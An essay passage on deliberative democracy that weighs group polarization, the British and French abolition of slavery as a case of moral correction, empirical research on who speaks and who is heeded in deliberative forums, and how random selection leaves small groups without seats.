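The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has warned about *group polarization*, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme when they talk to one another. They hear mostly arguments for the side they already favor, and nobody wants to seem less committed than the rest. Their shared errors can also grow. If this always happened, counterpublics would tend to make people more confident without making them better informed.

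*Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (Grönlund, Herne and Setälä, 2015) tested the warning in Finland. The researchers used a survey to find people with permissive or restrictive views on immigration, then randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. All the discussions followed the norms and procedures of organized deliberation. Participants who opposed immigration became more tolerant even in like-minded groups, and participants learned similar amounts in both kinds of group.

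Another Finnish experiment suggests that the rules made the difference. It put 187 people into like-minded groups to discuss the status of the Swedish language in Finland. Some groups had a facilitator and rules, while others simply talked. Opinions tended to become more extreme in the groups that simply talked, and the rules reduced that tendency.

These results weaken Sunstein's objection to organized enclaves, or separate groups inside a larger process. They do less to answer it for counterpublics that run themselves, as most do. The Finnish groups also consisted of people who shared an opinion, and opponents of immigration are not a subordinated group in Fraser's sense.

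*Talking with like-minded people* addresses inequality more directly, using an experiment with 207 participants. Participants with fewer resources felt more equal in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, but those with more resources tended to be more active in both. Separating people by opinion did not remove the differences in confidence and education they brought with them. In a meeting of cleaners, those who had been to college might likewise do most of the talking.

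Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond (2009), in *Deliberative democracy and inequality*, used a case study to argue that civic forums should include enclaves for disempowered people. They found that participants could gain political knowledge and trust, consider a range of views without falling into groupthink, and persuade outsiders that their discussions were legitimate. A case study can show that these results are possible, but organizers can't use it to estimate how often they will occur.

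People are sometimes right to become more extreme. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, question treating polarization as a suspicious result and moderation as a good one. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, the participants who polarized did not differ in social and economic, cognitive or emotional profile from those who moderated. When Kate Harps began to blame her workplace instead of herself, she moved toward the extreme on a scale of how seriously women took harassment, and she was right to. But members of black pill forums also moved toward an extreme. Someone has to examine the reasons for a shift in opinion, because its size doesn't show whether the group has learned something.

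### Leaving and coming back

The case for separation is strongest early in an inquiry, when people are still deciding what their problem is and what to call it. They need control over their own agenda and privacy from anyone who can punish them. The case is much weaker once they have a claim that others could check. Brownmiller's myth about Black men and rape survived partly because the people who could have corrected it were in separate discussions. A counterpublic therefore needs members who also belong to other groups, as Black feminists did, and who will bring in outside criticism and share its ideas with those groups.

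A common forum can include separate meetings for particular groups. *Affinity Groups, Enclave Deliberation, and Equity* (Abdullah, Karpowitz and Raphael, 2016) describes several ways to combine these enclaves with discussions among more representative samples of the public and with government, and illustrates its design principles with a series of American dialogues on racism. For example, cleaners might meet alone, join a mixed discussion, and then meet alone again to consider whether the others had understood them. The second private meeting matters because people may agree to a summary in mixed company and realize only afterward that it left out their main point.

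The return would achieve little unless the common forum let groups add items to its agenda in their own terms and gave them reasons when it rejected a claim. Otherwise it could welcome every report and ignore them all, like Wu's dominant group. A long reflection that met these conditions would have to give up most of its single agenda and single vocabulary, but it could keep a common standard of argument if that standard admitted stories that pass Dryzek's test.

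The few binding decisions are harder to give up, and marginalized groups have their own reason to want them, because they need an institution that can act on their demands. Fraser (2007), in *Transnationalizing the Public Sphere*, asks whether public opinion can be legitimate and effective when the public extends beyond any one state. Working Women United could press its case before courts and a federal agency with the power to act on it, whereas a worldwide counterpublic might persuade millions of people and still find no institution able to stop the practice it opposed. A common body that decided a few irreversible questions would give such groups somewhere to take their case, provided they could keep meeting and arguing after they lost.

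## What does the abolition of slavery show about correcting moral error?

British opponents of slavery met and argued for about 50 years, from the founding of their national society in 1787 to the end of forced labor for freed people in 1838. Their ideas were much older. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown told 80,000 Hours that late Roman and early medieval legal thinkers already thought slavery was against nature, and that Europeans had talked about natural rights for centuries without extending them to enslaved Africans. This long delay suggests that time and good arguments are not enough to correct a moral error.

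Elizabeth Anderson uses abolition as her main case study of how societies learn about morality. She thinks resistance by enslaved people did a great deal to correct the moral error of slavery, while reasoning among privileged people did little. The philosopher Agnes Tam thinks Anderson has misread the British abolition campaign.

### Why argument did not settle the dispute

According to Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, Anderson holds that people who can enforce their wishes without answering to anyone find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right, and that they distort the facts or a moral principle, often without noticing, until a duty no longer applies to them. In *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices* (2015), Anderson argues that people did this with three methods that moral philosophers still use.

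The Golden Rule requires people to treat others as they would want to be treated. A slaveholder could accept this and claim to be the kind of master he would want if he were a slave. When he imagined himself in the slave's place, he would have to rely on his own beliefs about what that life was like. Slavery's defenders said that enslaved people were better off than Northern workers, whose employers dismissed them in a recession. A slaveholder who believed this would imagine a secure and fairly contented life. Reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two fit together, did not clearly favor abolition either, because white abolitionists shared many premises about authority, the Bible and race with their opponents.

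Anderson's evidence is mainly about people who had a stake in slavery. These methods may have worked better on people who had none, and abolitionists needed to persuade those people too.

### Condorcet's timetable

The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet owned no plantation and hated slavery. Bergès's *Slavery, the French Revolution and Condorcet's Childhood Argument* examines the book Condorcet published against it in 1781. Condorcet called slaveholders criminals and said nobody owed them compensation. He also thought slavery had left its victims like children, unable to live freely without harming themselves or others, so he wanted to free them gradually. Children born after the law passed would become free at 35, and those under 15 when it passed would become free at 40. Anyone older could choose at 50 whether to stay with the master or move to an institution that would feed them.

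A one-year-old would therefore have waited 39 years. Bergès doubts that many people would have lived long enough to be freed, given how harsh life was in colonies like Saint-Domingue, now Haiti.

Some of Condorcet's worries were reasonable. Freed people would own no homes or tools, and their former masters might attack them. But he could have proposed giving them tools and restraining the masters, and he never considered asking enslaved people whether they would risk poverty to be free. In his preface, he told them he knew they would never read his book.

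In the Prindle Institute's 2018 podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson points out that Condorcet demanded equal rights for women at once, arguing that society was violating their rights. He said that slavery violated rights too, yet he accepted decades more of it. Many French women also had little education, so a lack of schooling can't explain the difference. If emancipation carried a greater risk of violence, that might justify some caution, but it wouldn't explain why Condorcet expected slavery to damage children who would be born after the law had passed.

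Other people saw the mistake without having been enslaved. The playwright Olympe de Gouges, who belonged to the same abolitionist society as Condorcet, thought that education made masters think of themselves as gods. Bergès suggests that de Gouges's own limited schooling helped her doubt that the uneducated were unfit for freedom. In 1824 the English abolitionist Elizabeth Heyrick compared gradual emancipation to keeping a gasping patient in a pest house, a hospital for infectious diseases, until he had learned to enjoy fresh air. The modest form of standpoint theory allows for such exceptions. Good analogies like Heyrick's sometimes persuade people, although Britain took another nine years to pass an emancipation law.

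### Learning from what people do

Anderson's second example is from after emancipation, when many freed people refused to work long hours on plantations and grew food for themselves instead of sugar. According to Tam's summary, white abolitionists took this as a sign of laziness and unfitness for freedom. Anderson thinks the freed people were recovering from injuries, feeding their families and spending time with them. They also wanted to be their own bosses, which was white republicans' own ideal of freedom. Like the manager who blamed missed shifts on bad planning, the abolitionists had accurate reports but never considered the right explanation.

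Anderson wants moral inquiry to include *experiments in living*, in which people try out different rules and see whether they can live with the results. She takes the approach from John Dewey, who thought people should test moral principles by their consequences. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after slavery as experiments of this kind. Freed people in each place contested the terms of their work. She argues that they gained more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them, and that they partly corrected racist beliefs about themselves.

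If only planters had interpreted these experiments, they would have drawn the wrong lesson, because they would have judged the results by the sugar crop. MacAskill's morally exploratory world would have the same problem if the people with the most to lose from an arrangement had no say in what counted as success.

Anderson's other method is *contention*, her term for making claims against the existing rules while interfering with their normal operation, as strikers and fugitives do. She told the Prindle Institute that a continuous stream of enslaved people escaped to the North, while no such stream of free workers went South asking for masters. This was powerful evidence against the claim that slaves were better off enslaved, because people risked their lives to escape.

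Determined listeners could dismiss even this evidence. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves ran away because of a mental illness he named drapetomania. For Anderson, contention therefore also serves to make it impossible for powerful people to carry on as usual. In a passage that Tam quotes, she writes that they "won't really listen to reason" until they can no longer routinely enforce their desires.

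Disruption forces people to respond whether or not the protesters are right, and slaveholders fought a war to keep slavery. Anderson finds resistance informative because she thinks morality consists of rules that everyone can will together. On that view, when people living under a rule refuse it, their refusal is direct evidence against it. Moral realists would give refusal less weight, since people can resist a just rule, but they could still treat enslaved people's escapes as good evidence of how badly slavery harmed them.

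### Tam's reply

Tam accepts that power corrupts moral reasoning, but denies that this explains why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. By Anderson's own standard, people who suffer a wrong must take part equally and directly in contesting it. Enslaved people in the colonies did not do so in the British campaign. Most of those who founded the societies, signed the petitions and boycotted sugar were white Britons representing enslaved people, who had little chance to make their own case.

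Tam considers the objection that revolts and the testimony of former slaves influenced the campaigners. She replies that enslaved people had always rebelled, so rebellion alone can't explain a breakthrough between 1787 and 1807.

Tam also doubts that Britons held a mistaken moral belief that the campaign could correct. In her reading of the historians, much of the public already thought slavery was evil, and its defenders in Parliament talked about trade and avoided questions of justice. Anderson cites John Newton, a former slave-ship captain, as someone whom abolitionists awakened to the evil of slavery. Tam notes that he may have changed his mind before the movement began and only later found the courage to say so.

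She argues that a social norm held Britons back. Following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, she describes a norm as a joint commitment that gives members of a group "We"-reasons, or reasons to act as one of the group. In the segregated American South, for instance, some restaurant owners would have made more money by serving Black customers but refused because other white people expected them to. Some of these owners later lobbied for the law that banned such refusals. Eighteenth-century Britons similarly took pride in their country's prosperity, property rights and free trade, and supported the slave trade as part of what they were proud of.

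Telling people in that position that slavery is wrong gives them no new information. Tam thinks the abolitionists succeeded because they argued, as Britons to Britons, that the trade disgraced the nation. Granville Sharp called slavery "a national sin", and campaigners described the planters as colonials who had corrupted English freedom. They emphasized the Somerset case of 1772, which many people took to mean that English law did not recognize slavery, but the ruling only stopped slaveholders from shipping people out of England by force.

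Tam says that enslaved people's resistance and the moral argument worked "in tandem" with national honor, and she does not claim that honor could have done all this alone. She admits that "We"-reasoning won't move a group to change if every member is ignorant of the wrong or afraid to mention it.

### Three tests

Black abolitionists were active in Britain from the start of the campaign. Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano, who had both been enslaved, belonged to the Sons of Africa and published widely read books. Tam replies that they were a small minority. She adds that Cugoano called himself African and was an outlier because he wanted to abolish slavery itself, while the movement opposed only the slave trade.

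This is a fair point about who ran the campaign, but it supports Anderson on who knew what. Cugoano demanded the abolition of slavery in 1787, and Parliament did not enact it until 1833. The majority's role may also look larger than it was, because abolitionists wrote the first histories of their movement. Thomas Clarkson, its chief organizer, published his in 1808, and Gresham College's *How to Place Slavery into British Identity* describes the abolitionists as master propagandists who distorted the past.

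The Haitian Revolution fits Anderson's account better than the British campaign does. In May 1791, France's National Assembly accepted a report that described enslaved people as being in "prolonged minority" and left slavery in place. In August, enslaved people in Saint-Domingue rose up. French commissioners there, who needed Black soldiers, declared emancipation in 1793. In February 1794, the national legislature seated a delegation that included Jean-Baptiste Belley, a former slave. The next day, it abolished slavery in all French colonies. Thirteen years earlier, Condorcet had proposed waiting decades to abolish slavery.

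But France was at war and stood to lose the colony, so its legislators may have learned less than their concession suggests. Napoleon restored slavery in other colonies in 1802. In Britain, opponents of abolition used the revolution as a warning, and the campaign stalled for years.

The Jamaican revolt began just after Christmas in 1831. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned a strike for wages, and tens of thousands of people joined what became an uprising. The authorities killed or executed more than 500 of them. White colonists blamed the missionaries and burned their chapels, and some missionaries then went to Britain to campaign for emancipation. Parliament passed the emancipation act in August 1833.

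The revolt was contention on a large scale, and it happened after the period that Tam discusses. It also supports her idea that two processes worked together, since British churchgoers heard about the revolt partly from their own missionaries and were angry that chapels had been burned. The Reform Act of June 1832 had also widened the vote and weakened the slaveholders' allies in Parliament. Because the revolt and the Act came within six months of each other, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to abolition.

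### Brown's history and the problem of one case

Brown agrees with Tam that belief was not the main obstacle to abolition. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he emphasizes the gap between thinking something is wrong and doing anything about it. He compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but do anyway.

In his account, the American Revolution began to close the gap. British writers mocked American slaveholders for demanding liberty, and Americans blamed British merchants for bringing the slaves. Neither side was proposing abolition, but their accusations made slavery seem blameworthy rather than a fact of life. Opposing it became a sign of virtue, which required little of Britons who owned no slaves. By then Quakers had spent decades developing their own opposition, in a religious society with no priesthood to silence dissenters. The dissenters succeeded mostly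 where slavery existed but did not dominate the economy, and made no progress in Barbados, where it did.

Brown also supplies the best evidence for Anderson against Tam. He says that the abolitionists never really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly everyone on the European side believed in racial inferiority in some form. The British public could therefore recognize that slavery was wrong and still misjudge what freed people deserved. The law of 1833 reflected this by paying £20 million to slaveholders and nothing to the people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former masters as "apprentices" until 1838. Few enslaved people had helped to direct the campaign, and it erred against their interests, as the objection to a single forum predicts.

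None of this establishes a law about moral progress. Anderson sometimes writes as if the powerful never listen until someone forces them, but legislatures have protected young children who never organized a revolt, and animals and future people can't resist at all. Counting each country's abolition separately adds little evidence. Brown argues that countries abolished slavery under Britain's example or pressure, although Haiti is a clear exception. By the earlier formula for correlated judges, 20 abolitions with a correlation of 0.5 would count as fewer than two independent cases. Tam's explanation rests on the same small sample. Abolition can show that a moral error may survive centuries of argument, which is enough to refute the idea that time alone will fix it, but not to establish how often this happens.

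### What a long pause would lose

If Anderson is right, a deliberation that suspended strikes, mass refusals and new ways of living would lose much of its best evidence, and powerful participants would lose their main reason to pay attention. Ord's version avoids most of these losses because it lets ordinary politics continue.

However, people cannot try an irreversible change and then withdraw from it, so participants would have to imagine its effects, as Condorcet imagined those of emancipation. Anderson calls this simulated deliberation and trusts it less than deliberation about choices people actually face. Small, reversible trials would help if the people living in them could leave and could help interpret the results. Waiting also does harm, and careful people can leave others to bear it, as Condorcet's plan left it to enslaved people.

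If Tam is right, a long inquiry could reach a correct verdict that few people act on. Petitions and boycotts showed each Briton that other Britons now expected something different, and a pause that discouraged mass action would remove that signal. Speaking to humanity as a single "we" might also weaken the appeal to honor, because a united civilization would have no rival to embarrass it. Britain and America embarrassed each other over slavery before either intended to give it up.

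## Who speaks and who is heeded in organized deliberation?

Small discussions are easier to study than the British abolition campaign, which nobody can rerun with formerly enslaved people in charge. Researchers can record a discussion, time each speaker and sometimes assign participants to groups at random. Political scientists have done this in laboratories, in Indian villages and in mini-publics, which are small bodies of citizens, usually chosen by lottery, that study and deliberate on a public question.

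Four measures matter in this research: attendance (who comes), speaking time (how long each person talks), uptake (whether anyone responds to what a speaker said), and influence (whether the decision reflects what the speaker said). A cleaner could attend a staff meeting without speaking, speak for ten minutes without getting a response, or ask for a schedule change and get a polite response but no change.

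Small losses in attendance, speaking time and response multiply. Suppose cleaners make up 20 percent of a company's staff but only 10 percent of the people at a meeting. If each cleaner speaks for two-thirds as long as anyone else, and what they say gets a response 60 percent as often, cleaners account for about 4 percent of the speech that gets a response.

### Who comes, and who stays

Open meetings attract an unrepresentative set of people. In the United States, about one in 1,000 registered voters takes part in a city council meeting in a given year, according to *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026). Older, white and Democratic residents are more likely to take part, and women are less likely. The paper also describes earlier research on planning and zoning meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston, where speakers were on average eight years older than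 the general voting population and more likely to be male.

Members of the public who speak at council meetings get less time than officials. In the five American city councils that *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) examines, they were 29.9 percent of speakers but had 18.7 percent of the speaking time, so on average they spoke for a little over half as long as officials did. Councils have some reason for this, since officials have to present the business of the meeting. But a council that reported only how many residents had spoken would overstate the public's share of the discussion.

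Organizers of citizens' assemblies try to make them more representative by inviting people at random and setting quotas for groups that might otherwise be missing. Lisbon's Citizens' Assembly had no such quotas. *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that the assembly's members more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education, much like elected officials.

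Quotas help only if the people selected can keep coming. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) compares dropout in three American and 22 Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out disproportionately often. An assembly can therefore meet its quotas at selection but no longer meet them after members drop out. The cleaners, whose hours were unpredictable, could hardly promise several weekends in advance.

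### Ninety-four groups of five

*Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker 2012) reports the best-known experiment on speaking time. The researchers recruited 470 students and other residents at two sites in the United States and put them in 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned each group a number of women, from zero to five, and a decision rule, either majority or unanimity.

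The researchers told participants that they would later earn money from a task, and that the group first had to choose the "most just" way to redistribute everyone's earnings. The options ranged from letting people keep what they earned to sharing everything equally, with guaranteed minimums in between. Groups had to talk without a moderator for at least five minutes, and took 25 on average. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track. Members voted by secret ballot, and then each privately named the most influential person in the group. The paid task turned out to be correcting spelling mistakes.

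In a group of five, an equal share of the conversation is 20 percent.

| Women in the group | Average man, majority rule | Average woman, majority rule | Average man, unanimity | Average woman, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Women spoke less than men in seven of these eight conditions, and the gap was statistically significant in five. Under majority rule, the gap disappeared only when there were four women. Karpowitz and colleagues had expected three women to be enough to help too. They suggest that women may need a large majority to overcome their disadvantage, or that the result is noise.

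Perceived influence followed a similar pattern. In groups where women were the minority, a woman came first or tied for first in 4 of the 16 groups that decided unanimously (25 percent) and 2 of the 16 that used majority rule (13 percent). If sex had made no difference, a woman would have come first in four or five groups under either rule, so women did about as well as chance under unanimity and worse under majority rule. No lone woman came first under majority rule. Where women were the majority, a woman came first in 73 percent of the groups that used majority rule and 53 percent of those that needed unanimity, when chance would give about 70 percent. With so few groups, different results in two or three of them could change the pattern.

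Women spoke less whether or not most of the group shared their initial preference, so the data do not support the explanation that they kept quiet because somebody else had already made their point. Their views on equality did not account for the gap either. Speaking time also seems to matter for influence. Karpowitz and colleagues estimate that differences in speaking time account for about 59 percent of the combined effect of gender mix and decision rule on the influence gap.

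All the participants were white and non-Hispanic, because studying race as well would have required many more groups. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the same rules would help Black women in a mostly white group. Women talked longest in all-female groups, which fits the case for letting people meet separately before they join a common discussion.

### Why unanimity helps whoever is outnumbered

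Under majority rule, three members of a group of five can settle the matter and ignore the other two. Under unanimity, any member can block a decision, so the group has a reason to hear from everyone. This protects anyone who is outnumbered.

A lone woman's share of the conversation rose from 13 percent under majority rule to 18 percent under unanimity, which is close to an equal share. A lone man already had 18 percent under majority rule, so the increase to 29 percent under unanimity took him well past an equal share. Because unanimity raises the share of whichever gender is outnumbered, it narrows the gap when women are few and widens it when they are many. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that outnumbered men take the rule as a signal to contribute as much as they can, and women to contribute at least something. That is plausible, but the experiment measured how long people spoke, not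 how they understood the rule.

Their advice is to require unanimity when men outnumber women, and to use majority rule when women are a large majority.

Ord hopes that a long reflection will end in a lasting consensus, which is closer to unanimity than to majority rule. The experiment gives small marginalized groups some reason to welcome that goal, but it should worry larger ones, because powerful people are often a minority and could use a unanimity rule to block change. Enslaved people made up roughly nine-tenths of the population of Saint-Domingue before the revolution, and an assembly of the whole colony that required unanimity would have given every planter a veto over emancipation. Unanimity can also put pressure on dissenters to give in once the group has heard them out.

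### Getting an answer

Researchers can study uptake in Indian village assemblies, which matter to the people who attend. The constitution requires every village to hold an open assembly, the *gram sabha*, at least twice a year, where residents can question officials about roads, water and welfare programs. In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019) used language-processing software to analyze transcripts from the southern state of Tamil Nadu. They found that citizens used the assemblies to challenge officials and demand transparency, but that women were less likely than men to speak, set the agenda or get a relevant response from officials.

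India reserves some village presidencies for women. These quotas made female citizens more likely to be heard. *Unheard Voices* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy 2017), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reports that the quotas had no discernible effect on how many women attended, how often they spoke or for how long. A study that measured only speaking time would therefore have missed the benefit of having a female president.

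*Unheard Voices* is mainly about a different remedy, which had almost the opposite results. The Pudhu Vaazhvu Project organized poor women into self-help groups for credit and job training, linked the groups within each village, and had them work with local government. The researchers compared villages in the project with similar ones outside it. The project nearly doubled the number of women at assemblies and increased how often they spoke by almost 45 percent. But women in project villages were no more likely than those in the comparison villages to steer the discussion or get a relevant answer. Discussion also shifted toward the project's own activities, which may have left less time for problems residents would have raised themselves.

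Since organizing women got them to speak and changing who presided got them better answers, a forum would probably need both changes to achieve both results. Even a relevant answer is a modest achievement, though, because an official can give one by telling a woman that there is no money for her street's water pipe.

Uptake is harder to secure when participants come from many countries. Europolis, held in Brussels in May 2009, was a Deliberative Poll, a format that the political scientist James Fishkin developed. In this format, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing material, discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, question experts and then answer the survey again. About 350 people from all 27 countries then in the European Union took part, and interpreters allowed them to speak their own languages.

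Gerber (2014), in *Equal Partners in Dialogue?*, studied 13 of the 25 groups during some 90 minutes of discussion about immigration. Eleven people never spoke, and the longest speaking time was more than 26 minutes. After accounting for factors such as education, knowledge and interest in politics, she estimated that women spoke for 48.5 percent less time than men. People from the mostly formerly communist countries that had joined the EU since 2004 spoke for about 54 percent less time than Western Europeans, although this estimate is quite uncertain. This East-West gap was largest in groups that included people from both newer and older member states. Participants had interpreters and didn't need to speak a foreign language, so fluency alone can't explain the gap.

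Gerber measured uptake by counting how many other group members referred civilly to a speaker's contribution at least once. Among those who spoke, working-class participants got 39 percent fewer such responses than others. Women and people from the newer member states did better on uptake than on speaking time. Gerber found no clear overall shortfall in responses for either, though women did get fewer in the groups that mixed the most nationalities. Speaking more often was strongly correlated with getting more responses (0.73).

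Replies also favored members of dominant groups. Men, middle- and upper-class participants and citizens of older member states tended to respond to one another. In most groups, women, working-class participants and citizens of newer member states also responded more to members of those dominant groups than to people like themselves. Gerber connects this to the bias in favor of high-status groups that Jost found among disadvantaged people. If she is right, urging the most talkative people to listen better would correct only part of the imbalance.

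Some contributions may have deserved more attention than others. Transcripts alone can't rule this out, but an experiment can hold the argument constant. The political scientist Edana Beauvais presented people with identical arguments from a character who seemed to be either a man or a woman, and reported in 2021 that the woman's arguments carried less authority. This comes close to measuring testimonial injustice directly, at least for women.

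### Whose wishes prevail?

Speaking and getting an answer matter less if the decision has already been made. Ban and Rao (2008), in *Is Deliberation Equitable?*, matched transcripts of 131 Indian village meetings with surveys of what households wanted. Households with more landed wealth were more likely to have their preferred public good mentioned. Meetings also discussed that good for longer and were more likely to decide to provide or repair it.

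*Unheard Voices* describes more encouraging later research, from 2012, which found that these assemblies tend to reflect the preferences of the median household. But members of a household can disagree, and its recorded preference may be only the husband's.

The most substantial evidence against domination comes from Deliberative Polls. In a study published in 2022, the political scientist Robert Luskin and colleagues examined 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue, from 21 polls, to see whether each group's average opinion moved toward the initial views of its socially advantaged members. They found no routine or strong movement in that direction, and the slight pattern they found ran the other way. This seriously challenges the claim that privileged people always get their way in discussion. Fishkin's format gives everyone the same balanced briefing and asks for no group decision,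 so participants may have less reason to defer to whoever sounds most confident.

The finding does not show that the groups learned what their less advantaged members knew. Discussion can leave a shared bias in place even when no one moves toward the advantaged members' views. A group could also move away from those views because of something an expert said, yet overlook a cleaner's account of her week.

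Opinion change is generally a poor measure of learning. Gerber points out that a listener can take an argument seriously and still reject it. People can also change their minds without finding an argument convincing, because they are tired or don't want to be the last to hold out. Christopher Karpowitz and other political scientists reported in 2024 that jurors of color changed their opinions more often than white jurors, and that this altered verdicts. A count of changed votes cannot show whether the jurors of color were more open to persuasion or under more pressure.

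In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) found that participants changed their opinions more often when the discussion included more rational justification, which suggests that reasons matter. They also found that working-class members were less likely to contribute to a high standard of deliberation. Their index scores the quality of people's speech, including how well speakers justify their claims. Sanders and Young would say that this index partly measures who has practiced speaking that way. A working-class participant with a low score may have had less to offer, or may have contributed in a form that the index undervalues.

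### What organizers can change

Gaps in participation vary widely with the format. Participation was unequal by gender, education and age in face-to-face deliberations in Denmark and Finland, but Gerber reports no such gaps in two online Deliberative Polls in 2004 and 2005. *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* argues that such inequalities are avoidable, and cites carefully designed online town halls with broad and equal participation. Online platforms can hide a speaker's race, age and gender, and prevent interruptions.

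When people's position is part of their evidence, hiding who they are weakens that evidence. A cleaner's account of the schedule is worth hearing because she works it, so she has to be able to say that she is a cleaner. Preventing interruptions doesn't have this drawback, and seems an easy rule to recommend.

Human moderators can invite quiet people to speak and stop others from taking over. But they often fall short, as they did at Europolis, where every group had a trained moderator. Karpowitz and colleagues note that moderators tend to focus more on airing different views than on who gets to speak. The political theorist Afsoun Afsahi tested more deliberate techniques with students, such as publicly praising participants for listening and collaborating, or requiring them to present someone else's opinion instead of their own. She found that such techniques could reduce inequalities between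 men and women. But her students already knew one another, which made them an easier group than the strangers from 27 countries at Europolis. Repeated invitations to speak may also embarrass someone who feels she knows nothing about a technical subject.

Moderators also have power. At a 2004 national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, organizers assigned discussion leaders to groups at random, and the leaders strongly influenced what the groups concluded. Organizers who rely on moderators to protect marginalized speakers therefore have to consider who the moderators are and who can correct them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how practitioners try to counter unequal power in recruitment and facilitation. It also quotes the political theorist Marit Hammond's warning about processes that look empowering but "only serve to pacify democratic demands".

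Small groups leave more time for each person. In a 90-minute discussion, an equal share is 18 minutes in a group of five and less than six in a group of 16. A single conversation among 10 billion people, with one minute each and no breaks, would last about 19,000 years, nearly twice as long as the reflection MacAskill imagined. A civilization-wide inquiry would therefore have to take place mostly in small groups linked by summaries. Even if everyone in every group had equal time to speak, a cleaner's point would not reach other groups if the summary left it out.

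Before anyone speaks, organizers also set an assembly's remit, pick the experts and decide how members will reach and validate their recommendations. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, argues from the Irish citizens' assemblies that evaluators should examine who governs a mini-public as well as how well its members deliberate. A remit to consider the cost of childcare, for instance, could exclude who should bear the risk of unpredictable hours, even if members shared their time fairly.

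Whether participants are heeded also depends on what happens after the deliberation ends. In 2019 and 2020, a French citizens' convention of 150 people drew up proposals on climate change. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government later weakened or dropped many of them. A member could have had her full share of the discussion and persuaded every other member, and still had her proposal dropped before it reached parliament.

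## How can participants be chosen so that different standpoints are present?

An assembly can share out its speaking time perfectly and still miss a standpoint because nobody who has it is in the room. Many organizers try to prevent this by choosing members at random. If they draw *n* people from a large population, a group that makes up a share *p* of that population gets no seats with probability

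(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a group makes up 0.5 percent of the population, or about 40 million people worldwide, the probability that a randomly selected panel of 100 includes none of its members is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. For a panel of 1,000, the probability is about 0.007.

| Group's share of the population | No members on a panel of 100 | At least two on a panel of 100 | No members on a panel of 1,000 | At least two on a panel of 1,000 |
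|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 96% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 9% | 0.7% | 96% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 0.1% | 61% | 9% |

The chance of seating two members of the same group matters because people achieve a standpoint by reflecting together. If a panel has only one cleaner, she can describe her week, but the other panelists can't tell her whether her troubles are typical. There are also many small groups. If 20 groups, each 0.5 percent of the population, have something to add on a question, a random panel of 100 will leave out about 12 of them on average.

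### Does it take a member of the group?

A well-briefed outsider could perhaps speak for the groups that are left out. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) gives a qualified defense of descriptive representation, in which representatives share relevant characteristics or experiences with the people they represent. She accepts much of the case against it. Carol Swain, who studied Black members of the U.S. Congress, had concluded that electing more of them would not necessarily do more for Black people's tangible interests. Even Iris Marion Young, who favored representing groups, wrote that similarity to constituents "says nothing about what the representative does".

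Mansbridge replies that similarity matters more for discussion than for voting. A right-handed legislator who fears losing left-handers' support will vote the way left-handers want. But discussions go in unplanned directions, and someone who has lived with a problem is more likely to notice when it comes up.

Mansbridge thinks this advantage is greatest under two conditions, one of which is mistrust between groups. In 1970, campaigners for an Equal Rights Amendment to the U.S. Constitution relied on a sympathetic senator, Birch Bayh. He suggested wording based on the existing guarantee of racial equality, but they rejected it as too weak. One of his young male aides had reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks they might have accepted the same advice from a female legislator, and that the clearer wording would very probably have led to ratification. Nobody can test that, but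 the case illustrates how mistrust can make people reject good ideas as well as keep quiet about their own.

The other condition is that interests are *uncrystallized*, meaning that the issue is too new for people to have worked out what they want or for parties to have taken positions. Sexual harassment was such an issue in 1974. In *Contingent Yes Revisited*, Mansbridge adds the example of the Black Maternal Health Caucus in Congress, whose new ideas depended on Black women being there and talking to one another. Interests would also be uncrystallized on many of the questions in a long reflection. Few people have a settled position on redesigning human biology, so no one could brief an outsider on what a group thinks about it.

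The political theorist Anne Phillips makes a similar point in *The Politics of Presence* (1995). Parties offer their ideas in packages, so a voter who picks one for its tax policy has no say over questions that none of the packages cover. Phillips argues that excluded groups need to be present while people are still drawing up the options. She also thinks that members of a disadvantaged group will usually argue for it more vigorously than outsiders would, and that their presence shows they count as equals.

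Young's own defense, in *Inclusion and Democracy*, depends on separating three things a representative might bring. An *interest* is something that affects a person's prospects, such as the cleaners' interest in predictable hours. An *opinion* is a judgment about what should happen, and the cleaners may disagree about whether to rely on a union or a new law. A *social perspective* is the set of experiences, assumptions and questions from which people in similar positions start. The cleaners would probably all ask how much notice any new schedule gave. Young's example is the *Pittsburgh Courier*, an African American newspaper whose writers held widely varying political opinions but approached the news from a recognizably Black perspective.

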